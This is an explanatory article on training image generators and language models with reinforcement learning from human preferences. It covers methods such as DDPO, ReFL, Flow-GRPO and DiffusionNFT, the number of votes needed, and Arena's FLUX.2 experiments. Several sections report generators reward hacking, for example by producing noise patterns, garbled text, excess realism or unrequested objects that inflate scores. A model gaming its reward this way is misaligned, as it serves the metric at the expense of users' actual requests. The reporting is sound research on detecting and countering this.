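*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) solves this by treating each denoising step as a decision. At each step, the model takes the prompt and the noisy picture and samples a slightly cleaner picture from a bell curve of possibilities, so the probability of that choice is easy to calculate. The paper's method, DDPO, applies the policy gradient to these steps in place of tokens. The reward is zero until the last step, when the finished picture gets its score, and that score counts for every step.

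DDPO works with any numerical reward. The researchers trained one model to make pictures that compress into small JPEG files, and another to make pictures that score highly on an aesthetic predictor fitted to 176,000 human ratings. DDPO did better than methods that retrain on finished pictures weighted by reward, but it needs a great many pictures because each provides only one score.

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at the same idea in *DPOK* and added a KL penalty. They couldn't calculate the penalty for the finished picture either, so they added up the divergences at all the denoising steps, which gives an upper bound on the true value. In their experiments, this generally produced better pictures that matched their prompts more closely than supervised training on the same reward, which tends to over-saturate colours. It takes more compute, because the starting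 model has to run alongside the policy to measure the divergence.

### Sending gradients through the reward model

An image reward model is a neural network, so a computer can calculate how its score would change if any pixel became slightly lighter or darker. It can then trace those changes back to the generator's weights. This gives the generator a direction of improvement for every pixel instead of one number per picture. It doesn't work the same way for translation, because a language model picks separate tokens and no token lies halfway between "fiddle" and "violin".

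*ImageReward* (2023) introduced a method called ReFL. It stops the 40-step denoising process at a random point in the last ten steps, predicts the finished picture in one jump, scores it, and sends the gradient back through that single step. It uses late steps because the predicted pictures all score badly during the first 15 or so, and the good ones clearly stand out only after about 30. To stop the generator from fitting the reward too quickly, ReFL mixes in ordinary training on real pictures. People preferred its output to the original model's in about 59% of comparisons.

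In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) instead run the sampling process to the end and send the gradient back from the finished picture. Their method, DRaFT, can send it back through all 50 steps, but the gradients sometimes explode, so they found it better to go back through only the last few. On one aesthetic score, the model learned over 200 times faster than with DDPO.

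*ImageReward* reports that training on the very last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results, but Clark and colleagues found that it gave the best reward for the compute. They improved it by adding a little noise to the finished picture twice and training on both noisy copies, which was about twice as efficient for roughly 10% more compute. The two setups differed in several ways, including the reward models and Clark and colleagues' use of small add-on weights instead of retraining the generator directly, so it's hard to say which difference explains the results.

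The method needs a differentiable reward, which rules out a person's vote or a file size. It also gives the generator detailed information about the reward model's weaknesses. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that this makes ReFL and DRaFT more prone to reward hacking, and that they often produce over-detailed pictures with a fine noise pattern. The paper promotes a rival method, but Clark and colleagues also saw their generators improve at first and then collapse to very similar high-scoring pictures.

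### Adding randomness to flow models

Many newer image generators are flow models, which follow a fixed path from their initial noise to the finished picture. This is efficient, but it leaves the policy gradient no random choices along the way to reinforce or discourage.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds fresh noise at each step and adjusts the path to compensate. In theory, this makes each path random but leaves the overall spread of pictures at every step unchanged. GRPO can then compare a group of pictures made from one prompt and assign each finished picture's advantage to every step of the path that produced it.

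Too little noise makes the pictures so alike that rewards rise slowly, while far too much ruins picture quality, so the reward drops to zero and training fails. The researchers also found that they could train on rough pictures made in 10 steps and still use 40 steps after training. This made training more than four times faster without reducing the final reward, presumably because the rough pictures were good enough to rank.

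In the Flow-GRPO paper's tests, the method beat supervised training and a version of DPO by a large margin. However, the added randomness restricts developers to simpler and slower samplers. *Flow-Factory* (2026), a software toolkit, includes MixGRPO, a variant that uses less compute and adds noise at only one or two steps. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) proposes a way to avoid the conversion to random sampling altogether.

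### Training on finished pictures

Developers first train an image generator by adding noise to real pictures and having the model predict the direction between each picture and the noise. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same procedure for reinforcement learning, with the model's own pictures in place of real ones.

Each picture gets a weight w between 0 and 1, depending on how its score compares with the others for the same prompt. In the version that Ban and colleagues use, the four scores from the GRPO example would become weights of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, if the standard deviation across the batch were 1. The loss is:

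w × (error of the positive prediction)² + (1 − w) × (error of the negative prediction)²

Both predictions mix the current model's prediction with that of the old model that made the pictures. The positive one moves from the old model's prediction towards the current model's, and the negative one moves the same distance in the opposite direction. With a weight of 0.6, the loss is lowest when the current model has moved slightly from the old prediction towards one that would recreate the picture. With a weight of 0.4, it is lowest when the model has moved slightly away from that picture. At exactly 0.5 the two pulls cancel and the rest of the loss keeps the model where it was, so here too the model learns nothing from equal scores.

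DiffusionNFT needs only the finished pictures and their scores, so developers can use any sampler and don't have to store the path through the noise or calculate probabilities. Zheng and colleagues found it 3 to 25 times more efficient than Flow-GRPO on four tasks. The largest gain was on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right colours and places. DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took over 5,000 to reach 0.95. A program can check those properties, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the method would work for beauty.

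The method needs the low-scoring pictures, because training only on the good ones led to collapse. It also still needs many pictures for each training step. Ban and colleagues generate 1,152 from 48 prompts and give each picture one overall weight. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) has since extended the approach to another type of flow model.

### Making the signal denser

One score per output gives the model little information, so an obvious remedy is to score the parts. *DeepSeekMath* does this for mathematical reasoning with a variant of GRPO, in which a second kind of reward model scores each step of a solution. Each token's advantage is the sum of the rescaled scores from its own step onwards. If the rescaled scores for three steps are +1, −1 and +0.5, the tokens in those steps get advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, so the last step is not penalised for the mistake before it. *VeriGate* (2026) also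 criticises ordinary GRPO for giving every step the same advantage.

Feedback on a translation can naturally be broken down by error. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) uses an automatic metric, xCOMET, to find faulty stretches of a translation and grade each one as minor, major or critical. Each token in a faulty stretch then gets a reward weighted by that grade. The weights follow the guidelines that human annotators use but need further adjustment for each task, so rewarding individual tokens adds settings to tune.

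*Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) uses errors that people marked. Major errors have a weight of 5, most minor errors 1, and minor punctuation errors 0.1. Suppose a translation has "a story about" where it should have "an example of", and an annotator marks all three words. Penalising each word separately would also make "about" less likely, even though it is there only because of "story". The method therefore penalises the probability of the whole phrase and leaves training to determine how much each word's probability changes. The model can lower the phrase's probability mainly by making "story" less likely.

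Image researchers have tried to assign credit to individual denoising steps, for example in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) and *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026). Scores for the early steps are likely to be unreliable, since the ReFL experiments suggest that a reward model can predict little about a picture's final quality during the first third of the process.

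Denser rewards are less certain to help with style. Error marks can discourage some bad style, since an annotator might well mark "his legs refuse obedience" as awkward, but they give a plain, correct phrase the same reward as a delightful one. In the study by Ferstler and colleagues, readers' highlights of good and poor phrases usually matched their overall choice. This suggests that much of what readers like in a 300-word passage can be traced to particular phrases, and that marking those phrases could be worth the effort. However, this is a correlation from a reading study, and a model trained to earn highlights might crowd its sentences with striking phrases.

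Other stylistic qualities depend on the whole work rather than any one part. If a novelist repeats one plain word throughout a chapter, a translator may need to repeat an English word too. A weaker translator might use synonyms instead, but each would look fine in its own sentence, so an annotator checking one sentence at a time would have nothing to mark. The same is true of a narrator's consistent voice, or a picture whose colours work together. A single score for the whole work can reflect such qualities, but for a chapter the model then has to learn from one number for several thousand tokens.

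## How many human judgements are needed?

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a developer learns from one vote. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose 70% of readers prefer one of two translations, and the developer has no idea beforehand which one. A single reader's vote then carries this much information about which translation is the favourite:

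1 + 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) ≈ 0.12 bits

A vote would carry a full bit only if all readers agreed.

| Readers who prefer the favourite | Information per vote | Votes needed for a 95% chance that the majority picks the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 bits | about 270 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | about 65 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 15 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 3 |

Developers rarely collect 15 votes on a pair of outputs, but they train a reward model on votes across many outputs, so they don't need to determine which output people prefer in every pair.

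Careless voting increases the number of votes needed, because the information in each vote is roughly proportional to the square of the favourite's lead. If half the readers in the example click at random, the favourite's share drops from 70% to 60%, halving its lead, and the developer needs four times as many votes to learn the same amount. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives a similar square law for attention, and concludes that the total attention behind the votes limits what a reward model can learn, however many labels there are.

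Extra votes don't always help, either. The same paper shows that if attention varies from question to question, the Bradley-Terry formula can rank outputs in the wrong order. For example, a subtle translation might be far better than a plain one, but hurried readers mostly miss the difference and prefer it only 55% of the time. A flashy translation that is only slightly better than the plain one might beat it 80% of the time. The formula would then rank the flashy translation above the subtle one, and more votes from the same readers would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

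Even without careless voters, 0.12 bits is very little. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a training library, puts the yield of policy gradient methods at roughly 1 bit per rollout. That is already small compared with a language model's initial training, which provides a signal at every token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the resulting argument that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour the starting model already has. That may be enough for style, because a language model was trained on a great deal of good prose and the votes only have to teach it which of its many ways of writing people would prefer.

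### Early results with a few thousand judgements

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks using 700 human comparisons per task, and the results nearly matched training on the tasks' true reward formulas. They used 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game, with more mixed results. In one driving game, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the true reward because people gave credit for progress towards overtaking a car, while the game gave rewards only for completed overtakes.

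In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue short excerpts from books. Labellers picked the happiest of four continuations or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. A reward model trained on 5,000 of these choices then scored 2 million new continuations during GPT-2's training.

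In one excerpt, three people walk up to a police constable. The original model continued with lines such as "Hello, can I help you?", while the trained one had him wave the visitors in, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales". Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's for 88% of excerpts on the happiness task and 86% on the descriptive one. Models trained with 20,000 choices did hardly any better, winning 52% and 53% of comparisons against those trained with 5,000.

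These choices carried very little information about what a researcher would have chosen. A pick from four options can carry up to 2 bits, but on the happiness task the labellers agreed with the researchers only 38% of the time, against 25% by chance. If their other picks were spread evenly over the remaining three options, each choice carried about 0.06 bits. All 5,000 together carried about 300 bits, enough to store fewer than 40 letters on a computer. Some of the disagreement may reflect a consistent difference in taste, in which case the choices carried more information than this about the labellers' own preferences.

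Happy or descriptive prose is easy to train for because GPT-2 could already produce both and probably already represented the difference. A more exact target took more data when Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labellers with a program that always picked the text that scored as more positive. A smaller model then needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices to do nearly as well as it did with direct access to the score.

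Summaries were harder still. The model trained on 60,000 human choices mostly copied whole sentences from its source, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it was a quick way to judge accuracy. Using more choices didn't consistently improve the summaries. The model trained on 60,000 beat the one trained on 30,000 for 62% of the news articles but only 40% of the Reddit posts, a result the researchers attributed largely to noise.

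The early experiments were also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for an Atari game cost about $25 at the time. Ferstler and colleagues paid their readers roughly $5 per passage, which also covered other work. At that rate, 5,000 comparisons would cost about $26,000, and 5.6 million would cost $29 million.

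### From 10,000 votes to 5.6 million

Developers of image generators can collect many more votes. In October 2026, Ban and colleagues reported how the number of votes used to train a reward model affects the generator trained with it. They saved copies of their reward model at several points in its training and used each copy to train FLUX.2, an open image generator with 32 billion parameters. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, then compared the trained generators' pictures with the original generator's on 1,000 prompts.

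| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate against the original generator |
|---|---|
| about 10,000 | 53.7% |
| about 100,000 | 60.7% |
| about 500,000 | 61.1% |
| about 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The first tenfold increase in votes added 7 percentage points, and the next 56-fold increase added 3.5. The 95% confidence interval for the final result runs from 61.7% to 66.6%, but it accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts. The team trained one generator per reward model, so differences between training runs could add to the uncertainty. The results for 100,000 and 500,000 votes are therefore indistinguishable, and chance may explain part of the final rise. The training also rewarded following the prompt, so votes alone may have a different effect.

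The curve probably makes small datasets look worse than they are. The reward model went through its votes once, in batches of about 1,000, so the copy trained on 10,000 votes received only about ten updates. Ziegler and colleagues also made one pass through their data, but in batches of 8, so 5,000 choices gave them 625 updates. A developer with only 10,000 votes would choose smaller batches or larger steps, and might do better than 53.7%.

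### Choosing which outputs to compare

If votes are scarce, a developer could save them for the most useful comparisons. These are hard to identify because an ordinary reward model scores each output without indicating how reliable the score is.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, estimates reliability from the level of agreement among 100 small networks attached to a single 9-billion-parameter reward model. Each network combines a random part that never changes with a part that learns from the votes. On outputs similar to those in past votes, the learned parts compensate for the random ones, so the networks' predictions mostly agree. The predictions differ more on unfamiliar outputs, where the random differences remain.

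The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. Each network predicts the probability that one response in a pair beats the other, and the algorithm selects for a vote the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most.

For example, suppose all 100 networks predict 50% for one pair of poems. For another pair, half the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but a vote on the first would give no information about which networks are right, because their predictions are identical. A vote on the second would give about half a bit. In one real case, a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The networks' predictions differed least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

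The method also updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 votes, so people are always voting on the policy's recent responses. With earlier algorithms of this kind, the policy tended to improve for a while and then suddenly get worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat any response.

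Their method used fewer than 20,000 votes to match a conventional one that used 200,000. The conventional method collected all its votes on the starting model's responses before training the policy. Continuously updating the models with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than the conventional method, so choosing which pairs to compare accounts for only part of the tenfold saving.

All the votes came from a reward model instead of people. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on human feedback. For each vote, it scored both responses, converted the scores to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and used that probability to pick a winner at random. It also judged the final results. The simulated votes were noisy, but they were free of fatigue, changes of mind and circular preferences, such as favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. The prompts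 covered coding and mathematics as well as writing. With human voters and questions of taste, the reduction in the number of votes needed could be much smaller.

The paper also predicts a 1,000-fold reduction in the votes needed, with a million achieving the same result as a billion. The researchers extrapolated this figure by fitting a curve to each method's results and extending both curves far beyond the 200,000 prompts they had for training.

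In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, however, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that the size of the uncertainty is a poor guide by itself to which comparisons are worth making. Suppose a reward model estimates picture A's lead over picture B at between 1 and 5 points, and C's lead over D at between −0.5 and 0.5. The range for A and B is wider, but A wins anywhere in it, so their method would select C and D for comparison. In their experiments on real preference data, this improved efficiency.

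They aim to predict the winner of every pair, though, which isn't quite what a developer needs to train a policy. Near-ties take the most votes to settle, but choosing the wrong winner does little harm when the two pictures are almost equally good.

Picking comparisons at random is also a strong baseline. Christiano and colleagues used an early version of the disagreement method, with three reward models, and found that it made results worse on some tasks. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random choice with an uncertainty-based method for DPO, using the same number of labels for each, and reaches the conclusion in its title. An automatic judge supplied those labels too. Collecting votes on the policy's latest outputs probably helps when the task is hard, but clever selection is less certain to help.

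### Asking for reasons

Another way to reduce the number of judgements needed is to get more information from each one. Ye and Benton tested this on 1,000-word short stories in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, and used Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model from Anthropic, in place of a human expert. Claude wrote a detailed critique of each story, then gave the story a mark out of 100.

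The researchers first measured how much the policy improved when the expert marked every story it wrote. Its average mark rose by 39 points. They then tried to get the same improvement with fewer expert judgements, in a repeated cycle.

1. The expert critiques a sample of the policy's latest stories.
2. A second copy of Qwen3-8B learns to reproduce the expert's critiques and marks.
3. This small judge marks the policy's stories during several hundred steps of GRPO training.
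4. The expert critiques a fresh sample, and the small judge trains on that as well.

The method achieved the full improvement with 3 times fewer expert judgements (roughly 50,000 critiques), and about 80% of it with up to 20 times fewer (roughly 7,500). Even 7,500 critiques would take one person 1,250 hours at ten minutes a story.

The written reasons clearly helped. When the small judge learned from marks alone, even with as many judgements as the largest version used, the policy soon exploited its errors, and the expert's marks fell within 200 steps of each update. With the smallest amount of data, critiques worked as well without marks as with them. A critique can identify what the expert disliked, such as a clichéd ending or a flat character, which can't be inferred from a mark of 62 alone.

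Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and the expert that trained the small judge also measured the improvement. The experiment shows that a small model can learn another model's taste efficiently, but a human editor's marks may be harder to imitate, and people might be less consistent or explain themselves less fully. Using a version that put the feedback in the judge's prompt, they also tried choosing which stories to send for critique based on the small judge's uncertainty or its disagreement with the expert, but this did not help.

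### Is feedback really the bottleneck?

All of these methods treat human judgement as the scarce resource. One can argue, however, that people develop taste from feedback that is also noisy and incomplete. A young writer gets a few comments from teachers, some rejections and an occasional compliment. From these she develops her own sense of what works and applies it to every draft, including those nobody else reads. If models could do the same, outside feedback would only have to keep their own judgement roughly on course, and the lack of a verifier would matter less than it seems.

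On this view, the harder problem is exploration: trying new kinds of work and learning which ideas are worth pursuing. The value of a new idea may not become clear until much later. Chess players can think in terms of "king safety" instead of working through individual moves, but they need experience to learn when that concept helps. A language model doesn't get this kind of practice in its initial training, because it predicts text that people wrote and never chooses what to try.

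Arithmetic supports part of this argument. If a policy writes a sentence as good as Bill Johnson's in one attempt out of 10, a group of 64 rollouts will almost certainly include one to reinforce. If it does so once in 1,000 attempts, only about 6% of groups will include one. Better feedback on the other rollouts may still improve the policy, but it can't directly reward a sentence the policy hasn't written.

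The comparison with people is less convincing for feedback. A writer's teachers usually explain what is wrong with a draft, and the writer also reads other people's work and argues about it. This is much closer to Ye and Benton's critiques than to choosing between two outputs.

Their results also suggest that feedback can be the bottleneck. With an untrained copy of itself as the judge, Qwen3-8B improved only 8% as much as it did with the expert's marks. The policy started with the same abilities in both cases, so it could find much better stories once it had a judge that recognised them. Exploration may become the bottleneck later. When Ye and Benton continued training on the expert's own marks, the policy eventually collapsed into a narrow range of stories, even with as much expert feedback as it could use.

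## How far has this improved generated images?

In 2022, human ratings helped determine which pictures were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a small model that predicts how much people will like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION, a group that publishes open datasets of captioned pictures, trained the first version on 5,000 ratings. It used a later version to sort about 2.4 billion pictures, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained their first release on the roughly 600 million that scored at least 5.

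Schuhmann's team judged the predictor by how its rankings looked. Some larger networks predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but the team chose a simple linear formula because they preferred the pictures it ranked highest. The predictor ignores the prompt, so it can give a high score to an attractive picture that doesn't show what the prompt asked for.

### Early training on comparisons

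A year later, researchers at Tsinghua University collected 136,892 comparisons for *ImageReward* by having annotators rank pictures for 8,878 prompts over two months. People preferred the resulting reward model's picks to random ones 77% of the time. When the team trained a generator on the model's scores using its own method, ReFL, the new version won about 59% of comparisons with the original. Repeatedly retraining the generator on high-scoring generated pictures instead won 50% after one round and only 21% after three. The team was promoting ReFL, so its tests may understate how well rival methods work, but the same reward model clearly could make a generator better or much worse, depending on the training method.

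*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) gathered choices from people who wanted the pictures for themselves. Users of a web app wrote a prompt, saw two pictures, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the loser with a new picture. PickScore, the reward model trained on 583,747 of these examples, predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy. The researchers' friends and colleagues scored 68.0%, though they had to guess what each user had in mind. The aesthetic predictor scored 56.8%, the same as random guessing, which scores above 50% because the test gives partial credit for ties.

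Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to select pictures rather than to train a generator. They made several versions of each picture by changing the initial noise and adding stock phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. People preferred the version selected with PickScore to the plain model's picture 71.4% of the time. This method takes a lot of computation because the generator has to make many pictures for every one it delivers. The researchers also noticed that PickScore sometimes ranked a more attractive picture above one that followed the prompt more closely.

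Diffusion-DPO, also from 2023, adapted DPO to image generators by using a bound on each picture's probability instead of the exact value. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), Diffusion-DPO's developers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on a version of the Pick-a-Pic data with more than 851,000 pairs. A variant that learned from AI feedback did about as well.

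*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) later measured the effect with automatic scorers. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's average ImageReward score from 0.51 to 0.76, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to only 0.58. The average aesthetic score stayed at 5.99. These scores are predictions of what people would like, so they are weaker evidence than people's votes on the images.

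Generators have improved greatly since then. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, a public ranking, SDXL had 677 Elo points in late September 2026 and FLUX.2-dev, the open generator from the data-scaling experiment, had 1000. At that gap, people would choose FLUX.2-dev's picture over SDXL's about 87% of the time. But the two models differ in much more than preference training, so to isolate its effect, researchers need to compare a strong generator before and after that training.

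### What votes alone did for strong generators

Ban and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026. Most of them work at Arena, a company whose website lets users choose between pictures from two unnamed generators. They trained their reward model on roughly 5 million votes that Arena collected between April 2025 and June 2026, on pictures from more than 100 generators. During training, they slightly changed every picture's colours and added faint noise to make the model's scores less sensitive to fine pixel patterns.

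The two models trained were FLUX.2-dev, from Black Forest Labs, and the smaller Ideogram-4, which has 9.3 billion parameters and was the highest-ranked open model on Arena's leaderboard. The training prompts were 10,000 real requests from Arena users. A full run produces about 173,000 images, which other models score without human involvement.

The trained generator did 3.6 percentage points worse with a larger pool of 100,000 unfiltered prompts than with the filtered set. The filter removed requests to edit an existing picture, very short prompts, prompts that depended on obscure names, and prompts not in English, so the results provide little evidence about prompts of those kinds.

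As in the data-scaling experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained generator with its original version on 1,000 further prompts. After training on the preference reward alone, FLUX.2-dev won 50.7% of its comparisons, roughly a tie, while Ideogram-4 won only 26.6%, so by this measure training made it much worse.

As training went on, FLUX.2-dev's pictures stayed at least as attractive as the original model's but left out more of what the prompt asked for. Kirstain and colleagues had noticed the same problem in PickScore, and Umer and colleagues expect this kind of neglect when a policy trains against a single score.

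### Rewards for following the prompt

The team's first remedy was to have another Gemini model turn each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average. One user wanted a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, cassettes, keys and tiny skulls. The questions for that prompt include whether there are skulls in the picture, then whether they are tiny, then whether they are part of the mandala. If there are no skulls, the later questions about them fail automatically. During training, a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model answers the questions, and the reward is the share of yes answers.

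The checklist reward doesn't work alone either. FLUX.2-dev trained only on the checklists won 36.6% of comparisons, and its pictures lost detail and scenery. When it was trained on both the checklist and preference rewards, it won 58.9%.

However, the combination made the generator more likely to add things that made the requested content easier to recognise. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained generator drew the steam and also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

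A second checklist therefore penalises unrequested additions, but only when the user seems to want exactly what the prompt describes. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is a strict request, whereas "Cat in red moccasins" leaves the setting open, so adding a rug and a window isn't penalised. A language model labelled about 31% of the training prompts as strict. Two of the researchers checked 400 labels by hand and agreed with the model's strict-or-not decision in 89.5% of cases.

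Applying the penalty to every prompt gave a win rate of 60.5%, and limiting it to strict prompts gave 64.2%. Without the limit, the generator sometimes replaced a harmless background with flat white.

The table gives the win rates against each original generator, according to Gemini and to a second AI judge, GPT-5.4.

| Rewards used in training | FLUX.2-dev (Gemini) | FLUX.2-dev (GPT-5.4) | Ideogram-4 (Gemini) | Ideogram-4 (GPT-5.4) |
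|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% | 40.1% | 57.9% |
| Preference, requested content and unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| Final merged model | 66.0% | 57.2% | not tried | not tried |

All the Ideogram-4 runs, including the one in the first row, also rewarded the model for rendering requested text correctly. The team added this reward because training had made the model worse at lettering, one of its main strengths.

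Training on preference alone scored worst with both judges, Gemini and GPT-5.4, but their scores for the other options differed. Training Ideogram-4 on preference and requested content lowered its Gemini score but raised its GPT-5.4 score. On FLUX.2-dev, the penalty for unwanted additions raised the Gemini score by 5.3 points and the GPT-5.4 score by only 0.4.

### Cancelling the reward for known exploits

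Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the best FLUX.2-dev version so far and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled lettering, for example on a napkin, where the prompt had asked for no text. It also drifted towards photographic realism. When a prompt requested the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, the trained generator made something closer to a photograph, while the original kept to the style.

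The team built one detector for garbled text and another for excessive realism. Garbled text can be recognised from a single picture. Excessive realism is harder to judge, so the second detector compares the new picture with one that the original generator made from the same prompt. It applies only when realism would conflict with the request.

The detectors can cancel a picture's preference reward but cannot add to it:

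adjusted preference score = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference score, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the batch, and v is 1 if a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. If a picture is flagged, a positive score drops to 0 and a negative score is unchanged. The total reward is an equally weighted sum of the adjusted score, the score for requested content and, if the prompt is strict, the score for unwanted additions.

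Suppose four pictures for one prompt do equally well on the checklists, and two of them contain garbled text.

| Picture | Preference score | Garbled text? | Adjusted score | Adjusted score minus the group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | yes | 0 | +0.375 |
| B | +0.5 | no | +0.5 | +0.875 |
| C | −0.5 | yes | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| D | −1.5 | no | −1.5 | −1.125 |

The veto makes training favour B instead of A. But A is still slightly above the group's average, so the veto removes most, but not all, of the generator's incentive to produce garbled text.

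Under the veto, a picture that passes the detectors gets the same reward it would have got without them. A more obvious design would give every passing picture extra reward. D would then gain from having no garbled text, even though it is the least appealing of the four, and the generator could raise its reward by learning what passes the detectors. The team tried both designs on FLUX.2-dev, and the win rate was 52.6% with the extra reward and 63.5% with the veto. With PickScore in place of Arena's reward model, the rates were 41.9% and 57.1%.

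The veto changed which comparisons the generator won but did not raise its overall win rate, which had been 64.2% without it. The version with the veto won more often through accurate content and clean text, while the version without it did especially well on composition. Each also lost on many prompts where the other did not, so the team averaged the changes that the two training runs had made to FLUX.2-dev's weights. The merged model reached 66.0%, compared with 64.4% for a merge of two saved copies from a single run. That difference is small enough to be chance, although the same comparison with PickScore showed a larger one (62.6% against 56.1%).

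The team saw no clear exploits in Ideogram-4's pictures, so it did not run a second round. Each detector covers an exploit someone has already noticed, so a new exploit would require another audit.

### AI judges and human voters

The 66.0% figure is probably too high. The team saved a copy of the model at five points in each run and reported the best one, which it chose using the same 1,000 prompts as the reported win rate. On 791 prompts not used in that choice, the merged model's win rate was 60.1%. Ban and colleagues attribute the drop to that set's simpler prompts, but some of it may come from picking the best of five copies. They also trained with only one random seed.

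The judge was a Gemini model, and Gemini models also wrote the training checklists, labelled the prompts as strict or open, and filtered the prompt pool. The judge could therefore favour a generator trained to match how Gemini models interpret prompts. GPT-5.4, which had no such role in the training, gave the merged model 57.2%.

The choice of judge also affects which votes seem most valuable. With PickScore as the preference reward, the merged model's win rate was 62.6% according to Gemini, lower than with Arena's reward model, and 62.3% according to GPT-5.4, higher than with Arena's. So it is unclear whether Arena's 5 million recent votes produced a better training reward than the half a million older ones behind PickScore. The data-scaling results were judged only by Gemini.

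Arena put the trained generators on its live leaderboard, where users voted without knowing which model had made which picture. FLUX.2-dev scored 1133 before training and 1202 after. That 69-point gain corresponds to a win rate of about 60% over the untrained version. If the published margins are independent 95% intervals, the true win rate lies between about 57% and 62%.

The win rate from Gemini's judgements corresponds to a gain of 115 Elo points, and the one from GPT-5.4's to a gain of 50. The gain measured by voting fell between the two, though the voters also used different prompts and compared the generators with many others. They voted after the team had chosen which saved copy of the model to use, so that choice can't have inflated their result in the way it could have inflated the AI judges' figures.

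Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points, from 1204 to 1224. That corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons against the original model, with a range of 51% to 55% under the same assumption about the margins. The improvement is probably real, but a user might never notice it. After its training, FLUX.2-dev only matched the original Ideogram-4. Proprietary models were further ahead. OpenAI's best generator had 1385 points on the leaderboard that Arena (2026) published in June.

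Arena's users cast both the votes that trained the reward model and the votes that tested the generators, so the result shows that the method can please them. Other people may want something different. Artificial Analysis also ranks generators by blind votes, and in September the original Ideogram-4 led FLUX.2-dev by only 11 points there, compared with 71 on Arena.

### Krea 2's pipeline

*Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial image generator that the company Krea trained from scratch. After the initial training, Krea used supervised fine-tuning on a small collection of highly aesthetic pictures, then two rounds of preference optimisation, and finally reinforcement learning.

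Krea's first round uses many synthetic preference pairs, most of which include at least one picture from the current model. The second uses only human judgements, which Krea collects from its own staff instead of a crowd because they know the model's strengths and weaknesses. Arena's voters give Ban and colleagues far more data, but they see each generator only briefly and have no reason to watch for recurring faults.

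During this stage Krea ran into a weakness of DPO. The model can reduce the loss by making both pictures in a pair less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor. If the winner becomes 10 times less likely and the loser 100 times less likely, the odds shift tenfold in the winner's favour and the loss falls. But the model is now less likely to produce the picture people preferred, and more likely to produce others that nobody has compared.

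That is fine only if both pictures are worse than the model's usual output, and often they aren't. Krea found that the model gradually drifted from what it had learned in its initial training, and its pictures developed fine-grained artefacts. Lee and colleagues made STPO, a variant of DPO that changes the formula and adds a second loss to limit the drift. They describe it only in outline, so other developers can't easily check how much it helps.

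The reinforcement learning stage uses a method similar to GRPO, with separate rewards for general aesthetics, following the prompt, rendering text, and avoiding structural errors. The aesthetic reward accounts for most of the effect. Krea tried a model that compares two pictures at once, but settled on a faster Bradley-Terry scorer.

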